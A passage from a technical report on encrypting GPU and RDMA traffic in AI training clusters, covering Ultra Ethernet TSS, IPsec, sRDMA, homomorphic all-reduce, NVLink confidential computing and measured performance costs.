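where the symbol $\|$ joins the values together, the epoch is a number that the management program can increase, and the rekey value comes from the packet counter. All three values in the brackets are public. The standard function runs an AES-based calculation three times to produce a 256-bit key and a 96-bit mask that hides the nonce.

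The rekey value lets cards change keys without exchanging messages. AES-GCM becomes less secure if one key encrypts too many packets, and the designers put the limit between $2^{27}$ and $2^{34.5}$ packets, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. At 12 million packets per second, a card would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper limit in 34 minutes. In the specification's example, the rekey value changes about every 4.3 billion packets, so a card at that speed would switch to a new derived key about every six minutes.

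Cards that share a key must never use the same nonce. TSS prevents this by building each nonce from a 16-bit epoch, a 48-bit packet counter and the sender's identity. A card that restarts may have lost its counter and could begin again at zero, so unless it saved the counter, it must get a new epoch from the management program before sending anything.

All cards must also derive keys in exactly the same way. If one card even put the two halves of a key in a different order, the others could not decrypt its packets. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) list a correction to the formula for assembling the 256-bit key, to match the reference software.

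### How Ultra Ethernet handles replayed packets

TSS encrypts and authenticates packets but leaves replay protection to the layer above it, which numbers the packets of each connection. In the reliable modes that training software would use, the receiver discards any packet whose number it has already accepted. The numbers eventually repeat, so an encrypted connection must close and reopen after about 2 billion packets. A connection running at the full speed of a 400-gigabit card would do this every three minutes.

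A connection is most vulnerable when it opens. UET saves time by sending data in the first packet instead of completing a handshake first. An attacker could record that packet and resend it after the connection has closed. If the receiver treated it as the start of a new connection, it would write old data into memory.

Hoefler and colleagues describe two defences against replayed opening packets. The sender can ask the receiver for a random starting number, which takes one extra round trip, or both sides can store the number at which the last connection ended. Suppose a connection uses packet numbers 0 to 499 and then closes. The receiver tells the sender that it will now accept new connections only if they start at 500 or higher. It then rejects a replayed opening packet numbered 0, while the next genuine connection starts at 500 without delay. If the sender starts too low by mistake, the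 receiver replies with a valid number.

Management programs can also have cards reject packets from old epochs. One UET mode has no replay protection at this level because it keeps no record of what it has received. The mode is meant for operations that can safely run twice, and only the version of UET for scientific computing includes it.

Some signals from switches remain unprotected. A full switch may forward only the beginning of a packet so the receiver can quickly request the rest, but this removes the authentication tag. The specification therefore lets such a packet affect only sending speed and retransmission, not open a connection or write data. A compromised switch could still slow a job down with false signals.

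If too many packets fail authentication, the card must drop all traffic in that domain and alert the management program. This stops an attacker from making unlimited attempts to forge a packet. But someone who can send the card enough invalid packets might be able to deliberately interrupt the job, unless the operator sets a high threshold.

### One compromised member

When all the cards in a domain share a group key, the security of each card depends on every other card. According to the Ultra Ethernet specification, processes within a domain have no security isolation from each other. The table assumes an attacker who has taken the keys from one card and can also record traffic elsewhere in the cluster.

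| Key arrangement | What the attacker can decrypt | Whom the attacker can impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each pair | Traffic to and from the compromised card | That card, and its peers when sending to it |
| PSP | Traffic to and from the compromised card | That card, and its peers when sending to it |
| TSS, direct or cluster mode | All traffic in the domain | Any card in the domain |
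| TSS, client-server mode, one client compromised | Traffic between that client and the server | That client, and the server when sending to it |

Cluster mode doesn't protect against an attacker who has the domain key, even though it gives each sender a different key. Everything else used to calculate those keys is public, so the attacker can derive them all. The attacker can also decrypt traffic recorded before the break-in, if the cards were using the same domain key at the time.

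How much a group key adds to the damage from a compromised node depends on how the developers split the job. With full sharding or optimizer sharding, the node receives the complete weights anyway, so the key gives a weight thief little more. With eight pipeline stages, the node has only an eighth of the model. A group key would let the attacker read the other stages' traffic from a tapped cable or a compromised switch, while pairwise keys would keep that traffic secret.

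An attacker with administrative rights on a server shouldn't automatically get the key, because TSS requires the card to keep it in a protected area. The attacker could still use the card to send and receive that server's data. Flaws in a card's software, like the one NVIDIA disclosed in BlueField-3, could put the protected area at risk.

To remove a compromised card, the management program gives the other cards a new domain key or moves them to a new domain. Increasing the epoch isn't enough, because the removed card could also calculate the new epoch's keys. Cards accept both the old and new keys for a short period so that the job can continue. The management program is an even more valuable target because it distributes the keys of every domain it controls. The specification leaves manufacturers and operators to decide how this program checks a card's identity and delivers the key.

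### A 2026 proposal for IPsec without stored keys

Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), engineers at Huawei and China Mobile, propose a similar approach for IPsec in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, a July draft submitted to the internet's standards body. The draft builds on a planned new version of IPsec's packet format. Each endpoint receives one or more root keys and combines them into a master secret. It then derives a packet's key from that secret and information such as the trust group, the device or connection, the epoch and the direction.

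$$K_{\text{data}} = \text{KDF}(\text{master secret},\ \text{label},\ \text{context},\ \text{length})$$

A receiver that knows the master secret can decrypt a packet without storing a key for that connection. This would also help when several network cards work as a pool, because if one card fails, another can take over its traffic without first copying thousands of keys.

The draft covers AI clusters in which DPUs or switches connect several trust groups. A DPU at the border would decrypt a packet with one group's key and encrypt it with another's, so the packet would briefly be in plaintext on the DPU. Xia and colleagues want strict limits on what such a device may read and do, because an attacker who took it over could have access to more than one group.

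Much of the proposal is unfinished. It doesn't yet choose a derivation function or fix the position of each field in the packet. It also leaves replay protection unresolved, because a receiver that stores nothing about a connection can't detect a repeated packet. Operators would have to decide how much memory to use for this. The draft expires in January 2027 and isn't a standard.

### sRDMA: protection for each RDMA connection

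sRDMA, which Taranov and colleagues published in 2020, adds encryption to RDMA's own packet format instead of wrapping another protocol around it. It therefore works with native InfiniBand as well as RoCE. A program creates a secure queue pair, gives it a key and chooses a level of protection: authenticated headers, authenticated packets, or authenticated packets with an encrypted payload.

sRDMA encrypts only a packet's payload. The Ethernet, IP, UDP and base transport headers stay readable, so an eavesdropper can still see the queue pair number and sequence number, but can't change them without being detected. Three reserved bits in the base transport header indicate that a security header follows and how long its authentication tag is. The receiving card decrypts the payload.

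The 24-bit sequence number is too short for a nonce, but sRDMA avoids sending a longer one. Both cards keep a 64-bit counter and transmit only its last 24 bits. If the receiver has just accepted packet 16,777,210 and the next packet has the number 3, the receiver calculates the full number as 16,777,219, because the 24-bit number starts again at zero after 16,777,215. This works because RoCE and InfiniBand deliver a connection's packets in order. It would be less reliable if packets arrived far out of order.

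sRDMA can also derive keys. A program can give a single key to a protection domain, the RDMA term for a group of connections and memory regions that may be used together. The card derives each connection's key from this key, the addresses of the two ports and the two queue pair numbers. Key storage falls from 16 bytes per connection to 16 bytes for the whole group, though each connection still needs its own 10-byte counter.

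Separate keys for each connection protect users who share a card from each other's forged packets, which IPsec does not. A packet forged from one user's connection would have the wrong key for the other's, so the receiver would reject it. sRDMA also replaces the simple memory key with a cryptographic check, so a program can give another machine access to part of a memory region without exposing the rest.

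Taranov and colleagues built a prototype of sRDMA on a Broadcom Stingray card with eight ARM processor cores. The sending server passes data to its card, which protects the packet and sends it to the receiving server's card. That card checks the packet and writes the data to its server's memory. The prototype tested the design without a new chip, but the card's processor cores did work that would need dedicated circuits in a commercial version. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium cites sRDMA as an inspiration for TSS.

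### Switches that add gradients

Encryption between network cards conflicts with in-network reduction, in which the switches add up the ranks' gradients. AES-GCM encrypts a number by combining it with a secret value using exclusive-or, so the sum of the ciphertexts doesn't decrypt to the sum of the numbers. If two ranks each send the number 1 and AES gives them the secret values 5 and 6, the ciphertexts are 4 and 7, which a switch would add up to 11. Removing both secret values from 11 with exclusive-or gives 8, not 2. The authentication tags wouldn't match the sum either.

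The ranks could give the switch their keys, but then anyone who controls the switch could read each rank's gradient. The ranks could also go back to a ring all-reduce, in which only ranks do the adding. A third option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read.

*HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) applies homomorphic encryption to all-reduce. General-purpose homomorphic encryption is slow and makes data much larger, but an all-reduce needs only one simple operation, so HEAR can use much lighter methods. These rely on random-looking numbers that cancel out when the switch adds up the data.

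Position a of the earlier four-rank example, where the ranks hold 1, 10, 100 and 1000, illustrates the basic idea. Each rank adds its own secret number, called a mask, and every rank except the last also subtracts the next rank's mask. Each rank keeps only the last four digits of its result.

| Rank | Its number | Adds | Subtracts | Sends to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4821 | 7306 | 7516 |
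| 1 | 10 | 7306 | 2917 | 4399 |
| 2 | 100 | 2917 | 6048 | 6969 |
| 3 | 1000 | 6048 | Nothing | 7048 |

The switch adds the four numbers to get 25932 and keeps the last four digits, 5932. All the masks cancel out except 4821, which every rank has. Each rank subtracts it to get the correct sum, 1111. The masks hide both the individual numbers and the total from the switch. The ranks calculate new masks from their keys for every number they send, because reusing masks would reveal how the gradient changed.

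Masks cancel exactly with whole numbers, but accelerators usually compute gradients as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. A two-byte floating-point number keeps about three digits, so adding 4821 to a gradient of 1 could lose the 1. Ranks can convert gradients to whole numbers before masking them, and HEAR also includes methods for floating-point numbers.

Masking doesn't prevent forgery by itself. If a compromised switch adds 500 to the total, every rank subtracts the remaining mask and gets 1611 without detecting the change. Preventing this would require an additional check that still works after the switch adds the numbers. Some ranks also have each other's masks, so in this simple version ranks 1 and 3 could work with the switch to uncover rank 2's number. This matters little inside one company's job but more if the participants don't trust each other.

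### NVLink and confidential computing

None of the schemes for the scale-out network protects data that GPUs exchange over NVLink. Blackwell's confidential-computing mode does, for up to eight GPUs.

The mode also checks the hardware before the owner entrusts it with a model. According to NVIDIA, the manufacturer builds a private signing key into each GPU, and software can't read it. The GPU signs a report on its state, and the server's processor supplies measurements of the virtual machine running the job. An attestation service compares both with known-good values. If they match, the owner can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model, so the server's operator never needs to have that key.

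Because of the eight-GPU limit, larger jobs also need to encrypt traffic between servers. With hybrid sharding, a model small enough for one server could keep its weights on encrypted NVLink connections, but its gradients would still leave the server through the network cards. Those packets need IPsec, TSS or encryption by the GPUs themselves.

Encryption in the network card also leaves the gradient unencrypted inside the server, as it travels from the GPU to the card over PCIe. Hoefler and colleagues suggest combining TSS with TDISP, a PCIe standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines. The virtual machine verifies the card, then lets it access protected memory over an encrypted link. Without something like TDISP, the GPU must encrypt the data before sending it to the card to keep the operator from reading it.

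Some NVIDIA racks connect 72 GPUs through NVLink, nine times as many as a group of eight. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and called it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing, covering the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. If this works as claimed, developers could keep a much larger model's weights on encrypted links, but they would still need to encrypt traffic between racks.

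Other accelerator makers use Ethernet for their scale-up networks. Vaidya lists MACsec, PSP and proprietary methods as options for encrypting them, and describes encryption as one of the features that chip designers decide on for themselves.

### What is available in 2026

Some of these schemes are available in products, while others exist only as specifications or research.

| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
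| MACsec | Available in network hardware; the 2026 RDMA demonstration used a MACsec circuit with software RoCE |
| IPsec for RoCE | Available in network cards since Mellanox's ConnectX-6 Dx in 2020 |
| PSP | In use in Google's data centres; Linux support covers TCP, not RoCE |
| UET TSS | Specified in 2025; chip designs available for licensing |
| Stateless IPsec | Draft proposal from July 2026 |
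| sRDMA | Research prototype from 2020 |
| HEAR | Research system from 2023 |
| NVLink encryption | Available for up to eight GPUs in HGX B200 and B300; claimed for a full Vera Rubin rack |

The status of TSS is the least clear. Rambus offers TSS circuits for speeds of up to 1.6 terabits per second, but only as designs that chip manufacturers can license and build into their products. Vaidya lists TSS group keys as an option for scale-out networks in a table he calls illustrative. His summary of Broadcom's 800-gigabit Thor Ultra card mentions improved versions of RoCE but not TSS. A card can support UET without TSS because the specification makes encryption optional.

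To adopt TSS, a company with an existing RoCE cluster would need cards and software that use UET. IPsec is more practical if the company's cards can apply it to RoCE and the company accepts that all users of a card share the same protection.

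## What encryption costs in speed, latency and hardware

Encryption adds bytes to each packet and delay to each transfer, and it requires either special circuits or processor time. For the large transfers of a training run, the extra bytes and delay are small and can be estimated by hand. Published slowdowns are much larger, from about 10 per cent to a factor of 82, and depend mostly on what does the encrypting.

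### Extra bytes and packet counters

MACsec adds as many as 32 bytes to a packet, half for its header and half for the authentication tag. Taranov gives the same figure for IPsec and 16 bytes for sRDMA. The table shows this overhead for packets of different sizes.

| Data in the packet | 32 extra bytes | 16 extra bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1,024 bytes | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 256 bytes | 12.5% | 6.3% |

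Gradients and weights travel in long messages, so nearly all of their packets are full. In the 70-billion-weight example, each card sends 35 GB per step, which takes 0.7 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. With 4,096 bytes of data per packet, the extra 32 bytes add about 5 milliseconds. On an Ethernet network with standard 1,500-byte frames, RoCE packets hold at most 1,024 bytes of data, so the extra bytes add about 22 milliseconds to the same transfer.

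Operators who use in-network reduction face a much larger increase, because switches can't read encrypted gradients to add them up. If they go back to a ring all-reduce, each node sends about 280 GB per step instead of 140.

Packet counters also limit how long a card can use one key. At 800 gigabits per second, a card sends about 24 million full packets per second and uses up a 32-bit counter in

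$$\frac{2^{32}}{24.4 \text{ million per second}} \approx 176 \text{ seconds}$$

Each port would then need about 26,500 keys during a 54-day training run. MACsec's 64-bit counters would take thousands of years to run out at this speed, so only the cipher's limit on packets per key would make key changes necessary.

### Extra delay in each step

If encryption adds a delay $\delta$ to each step of an all-reduce, and each step must finish before the next begins, the total extra time for $N$ ranks is

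$$\Delta T_{\text{ring}} = 2(N-1)\,\delta \qquad \Delta T_{\text{tree}} = 2\log_2(N)\,\delta$$

If encryption adds 0.5 microseconds to each step, then with 1,024 ranks a ring takes about 1 millisecond longer over its 2,046 steps, and a binary tree takes 10 microseconds longer over its 20 steps. In servers with eight GPUs, a piece of the gradient leaves the server on only one hop in eight, so encrypting just the scale-out network would add about 0.13 milliseconds to the ring.

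An extra millisecond once per training step is negligible, but the delay can add up because PyTorch splits the gradient among many all-reduces. If each covered 44 MB, the 140 GB gradient would need about 3,200 all-reduces, and an extra millisecond on each would add 3.2 seconds per step if they ran one after another.

Larger all-reduces avoid most of this delay because the ranks can pipeline their transfers. Each rank cuts its piece into small chunks and sends the second chunk while the first is still on its way. The delay has little effect as long as sending a whole piece takes much longer than 0.5 microseconds. If 1,024 ranks exchange the 140 GB gradient in a single all-reduce, each piece is 137 MB and takes 2.7 milliseconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. With 44 MB all-reduces, each piece is only 43 KB and takes less than a microsecond to send, which leaves little time to hide the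 delay.

### When computation hides the cost

Because PyTorch sends finished parts of the gradient during the backward pass, a data-parallel training step takes roughly

$$T_{\text{step}} \approx T_{\text{forward}} + \max(T_{\text{backward}},\ T_{\text{transfer}}) + T_{\text{last}}$$

where $T_{\text{last}}$ is the time to send the last part of the gradient, which isn't ready until the backward pass ends. If the backward pass takes 6 seconds and the transfer takes 0.7, encryption could double the transfer time without noticeably slowing training. Once the transfer takes longer than the backward pass, each extra second adds a second to the step.

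Tensor parallelism offers fewer opportunities to overlap communication with computation, because a GPU usually needs the result of an all-reduce before it can start on the next layer. Small batches also make overlap less useful, because they reduce computation while the gradient stays the same size. If the GPUs do the encryption themselves, it competes with the computation that would otherwise hide its delay.

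### Software encryption on four GPUs

Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training with GPUs that encrypt everything they send each other. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this, so the researchers wrote their own AES-GCM programs for the GPUs and used the OpenSSL library on the server's processor. Their results therefore come from an emulation of confidential computing, not from NVIDIA's own implementation.

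The emulation was checked against the real confidential mode on a single H100 GPU. Training times differed by an average of 1.3 per cent for language models and by up to 16 per cent for image-recognition networks. But a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with others, so this check didn't cover the transfers that caused most of the slowdown.

The researchers tested six models, from the image-recognition network ResNet-50 to GPT2-XL. The table shows how many times longer a training step took with encryption.

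| GPUs | ResNet-50 | Average of all models | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | Not given | 16.8 (GPT2-Large) |
| 4 | 3.29 | 8.68 | 42.4 (GPT2-Large) |
| 8 | Not given | 16 | 81.8 (GPT2-XL) |

On four GPUs, GPT2-XL was 41.6 times slower. The average of 8.68 can't be the ordinary mean of the six slowdowns, because the slowdowns of the two GPT-2 models alone would bring that mean to 14. This average may be a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values.

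Encryption slowed GPT2-XL's training so much because PyTorch split the model's gradient into 142 all-reduces. With four GPUs, each all-reduce requires 12 encryptions or decryptions per GPU, or 1,704 per training step, compared with 60 for ResNet-50. GPT2-XL also left little memory for training text, so each GPU processed only one text at a time and had little computation to run while data was being encrypted. Without encryption, the all-reduces took up at most 2.6 per cent of a step.

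Lee and colleagues then set PyTorch to collect more of the gradient before starting each all-reduce. The last column of the table is the number of all-reduces multiplied by the overhead of each.

| Size of each all-reduce | Number per step | Relative encryption cost of each | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
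| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

Even at the fastest setting, 430 MB, encryption made GPT2-XL 3.03 times slower on four GPUs and 1.62 times slower on two.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Nine all-reduces of 430 MB cover only 3.9 GB, while the other rows cover 6 to 7 GB. The paper also says the new setting made training on four GPUs 7.31 times faster, but that would leave GPT2-XL 5.7 times slower than without encryption, not 3.03 times. Larger messages clearly help, but how much is uncertain.

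The slowdown also depends on how the GPUs exchange data. Training took 1.81 times as long with a tree all-reduce as with a ring, because GPUs in the middle of the tree had to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the result while the rest waited. Fully sharded training of GPT2-XL was only 21 per cent slower on two GPUs, probably because it needed just five exchanges per step.

### Hardware encryption on eight GPUs

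In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested one server with eight B200 GPUs, which have built-in NVLink encryption. They ran each test with confidential computing on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the performance loss is small.

| Model | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Slowdown |
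|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers (bf16) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The training overhead of 10 to 13 per cent given in the paper's summary leaves out the FP8 result. Asad and Grunseid attribute that result to FP8 shortening the computation, so that communication takes up a larger share of the step. Their measurements don't support this, because FP8 training was slightly slower than bf16 even without encryption. The FP8 software may have been poorly tuned.

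They also measured the connections themselves, using four of the GPUs. The speed of an all-reduce fell by 16 per cent, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, though the paper gives the loss as 10 per cent. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, which matters most for jobs that exchange many short messages.

Part of the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypted communication may have another cause. A 16 per cent loss of speed makes a transfer take only 19 per cent longer. For that to add 1.85 seconds to the bf16 model's step, all-reduces would have to take almost 10 of the original 13.95 seconds, with no computation overlapping them. The paper doesn't report how long the all-reduces took.

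Some of the slowdown may come from the time it takes to start work on the GPU. In confidential mode, the server's processor sends commands to the GPU over an encrypted channel. On a single GPU, this raised the time to start one operation from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. With eight GPUs, the time was about 31 microseconds. Confidential mode also prevents the NVLink switches from copying one message to several GPUs, so some software has to use a slower method.

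Encryption can cause a smaller slowdown when running a finished model than when training one. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, but 34 to 39 per cent with a standard version that made the GPU wait after every token. NVIDIA reports performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent on its own newer B300 GPUs.

The slowdown also depends on how operators split the model across GPUs. Encryption slowed one model by 14.5 per cent when it processed inputs of 32,000 tokens with tensor parallelism, compared with 1.9 per cent for another model that processed inputs of the same length without it. The models and the number of GPUs also differed, so splitting may not explain the whole gap, but tensor parallelism does send far more data that the GPUs have to wait for.

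### Why the two studies differ so much

The most likely reason is that Lee and colleagues ran the encryption as ordinary GPU software, which took processing time away from training, especially when calculating the authentication tags. They sped this up by splitting the data into chunks and processing each one separately, but the GPUs still had to do all the work. The B200, by contrast, encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware.

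The GPT-2 tests also combined many small all-reduces with very little computation. Each step took much longer with Asad and Grunseid's larger models. But their 41-billion-weight model used tensor parallelism, which normally makes communication harder to overlap with computation, so the way they split the job doesn't explain their lower figures.

Asad and Grunseid's results are the better guide to current NVIDIA hardware, but they come from one server and two of NVIDIA's own models. Lee and colleagues' results are more relevant to accelerators without encryption circuits, whose users would have to encrypt in software.

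### Confidential computing across servers

Neither study measured traffic between servers, where confidential computing could add much more overhead. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so a network card can't read data directly from a GPU's memory. The data first has to cross an encrypted connection to the server's main memory.

This connection carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU in the paper's main tests, compared with 50 for a 400-gigabit port. Using more processor threads didn't help, because NVIDIA's software encrypts each GPU's data on about one core at a time. At 10 gigabytes per second, moving the 35 GB that each card sends in the 70-billion-weight example would take 3.5 seconds instead of 0.7. Elsewhere, the paper gives a speed of only 3.5 gigabytes per second for data going to the GPU, at which the same transfer would take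 10 seconds.

A long backward pass might hide a 3.5-second transfer but probably not a 10-second one. Lee and colleagues also expect encryption on the server's processor to become the main bottleneck when a job extends beyond one server. TDISP, the standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines, could remove the detour through the processor once GPUs and network cards both support it. Operators who encrypt only in the network card, without confidential computing, can keep using GPUDirect and avoid this bottleneck.

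### Measurements on RoCE

The most detailed measurements of encryption on RoCE itself come from *RoCE BALBOA*, an open design for a network card that researchers at ETH Zurich presented in July 2026. They built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The card encrypted RDMA data at its full speed of 100 gigabits per second, and the encryption added 44 nanoseconds of latency. The researchers tested it in a cluster with ordinary switches and commercial network cards.

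The design encrypts the data but doesn't produce an authentication tag, so an attacker could still change packets without detection. A complete AES-GCM circuit would need more hardware and possibly more time. The receiver can't check a tag until the whole packet has arrived, which takes 82 nanoseconds for 4,096 bytes at 400 gigabits per second. A card that already waits for the whole packet to verify RoCE's checksum wouldn't lose any more time by waiting to check the tag.

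If decryption also takes 44 nanoseconds, each encrypted connection adds 88 nanoseconds of latency. IPsec adds this delay once, between the two network cards, while MACsec adds it on every cable. A packet that crosses five switches travels over six cables, so MACsec would delay it by 528 nanoseconds, close to the half microsecond assumed earlier. Chips designed only for networking run faster than FPGAs, so they could reduce this delay.

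The ETH researchers also tried encrypting on a server with 16 processor cores and reached only a small fraction of the network's speed. This result probably understates what processors can do, because the test used messages of at most 16 kilobytes, and coordinating the cores may take longer than encrypting messages that small. Asad and Grunseid measured encryption at almost 14 gigabytes per second on a single core, slightly more than a 100-gigabit port can carry.

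Taranov and colleagues report that their 2020 prototype of sRDMA ran at full network speed with less than 9 per cent additional latency. The network card's processor cores handled much of the processing in that prototype, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern 400-gigabit card would perform.

Google has used encrypted remote memory access in its data centres since at least 2020. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a network card that encrypts and authenticates all transfers with AES-GCM at 100 gigabits per second and handles up to 100 million operations per second. The card uses Google's own protocol instead of RoCE. To write to another machine, the card has that machine fetch the data, which helps protect against replayed packets but adds a network round trip. Most of the paper's authors worked for Google, so this isn't an independent measurement either.

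| Scheme | Reported speed | Added latency | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES in RoCE BALBOA, without a tag | 100 gigabits per second | 44 nanoseconds | University researchers testing their own design |
| sRDMA | Full speed of the prototype | Less than 9% | Its designers |
| 1RMA | 100 gigabits per second | Not given for encryption alone | Google |
| IPsec for RoCE | None found | None found | None found |
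| MACsec for RoCE | Full speed, claimed without measurements | Not given | Inavolu and Hasan |
| PSP for RoCE | None found | None found | None found |
| UET TSS | Up to 1.6 terabits per second, claimed | Not given | Rambus |

A limited search found no independent measurement of encrypted RoCE at 200, 400 or 800 gigabits per second. The ETH researchers wanted to compare their own encryption with the IPsec circuits in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card, which they had connected to their 100-gigabit network, but they couldn't get the required software to compile. On NVIDIA's developer forum, they got only a referral to the company's support for business customers. Outsiders may therefore find IPsec on such cards difficult to set up and test.

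### Chip area, power and price

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so encrypting 800 gigabits per second requires processing 6.25 billion blocks per second. A circuit that runs at one gigahertz and finishes one block per cycle can handle 128 gigabits per second. A card would need seven of these circuits for sending and seven for receiving. MACsec also requires circuits in the switches, so a switch with 64 ports at this speed would need 896.

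In *RoCE BALBOA*, encryption took up 5 per cent of the FPGA's logic elements, more than the 3.4 per cent for the rest of the RDMA design. AES takes more space on an FPGA than in a fixed circuit, so commercial chips should need less. The researchers estimated that encryption used 0.356 watts, compared with 1.745 for the rest of the design. If power rises in proportion to speed, an 800-gigabit card would use about 2.8 watts for encryption, compared with the roughly 960 watts that a GPU drew in Asad and Grunseid's training tests.

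Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes the company's TSS circuit, which stores its keys on the chip and has special memory for looking up the right key when a packet arrives. Rambus gives no figures for the circuit's latency, area, power or price. The search also found no separate price for encryption in commercial network cards, so it isn't clear how much it adds to what customers pay.

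In a training job with 16,000 GPUs, losing 1 per cent of the speed is equivalent to leaving 160 GPUs idle. If each step takes 13 per cent longer, the loss is equivalent to about 1,840 idle GPUs. A more expensive network card could therefore be worth buying if it prevents even a small slowdown.

Confidential computing can also increase the energy used per token, even when the GPU draws less power. In Asad and Grunseid's test with standard inference software, a GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 but produced 39 per cent fewer tokens, so each token took about 29 per cent more energy. Asad and Grunseid nevertheless say that confidential computing doesn't increase energy use, because GPUs draw less power while they wait.

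### Managing keys and finding faults

Operators have to distribute keys and replace them without stopping the job. According to Singhvi and colleagues, a program using standard RDMA has to reconnect to change its key, which they call burdensome and complex. Google's card can change a key with less than a microsecond of interruption.

In a large ring, short interruptions add up because one stalled connection holds up the rest. Suppose 1,000 connections each change their encryption key every 176 seconds, all at different times. If each change interrupted traffic for a tenth of a second, the job could be stalled for 100 of every 176 seconds. With interruptions of one microsecond, it would lose at most a millisecond over the same period.

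Encryption also makes network faults harder to investigate. An engineer who records packets at a switch can normally use the queue pair and sequence numbers to find which connection is losing data, but IPsec hides these numbers. It also prevents systems such as Bedrock, which checks RDMA headers in the switches, from detecting forged requests. Ultra Ethernet lets operators leave some headers readable for monitoring, but anyone else with access to the network can read them too.

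Engineers can instead record packets inside the network card, where the packets are still in plaintext. *RoCE BALBOA* reports that a recorder built into its card was invaluable for finding faults that appeared only during long jobs. The recorder can save only the packet headers, which keeps gradients out of the recordings. On a commercial card, engineers depend on the manufacturer to provide such a tool.

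When confidential computing is on, NVIDIA disables detailed performance measurements on the GPU because they could reveal protected data. The GPU's usual timers can also return negative times, which misleads software that uses them to choose the fastest way to do a calculation. Asad and Grunseid also found that earlier programs could leave a GPU in a faulty state that slowed later tests. One early run showed a 16 per cent slowdown for a job whose actual slowdown was only 2 per cent, so they restarted the server between tests.
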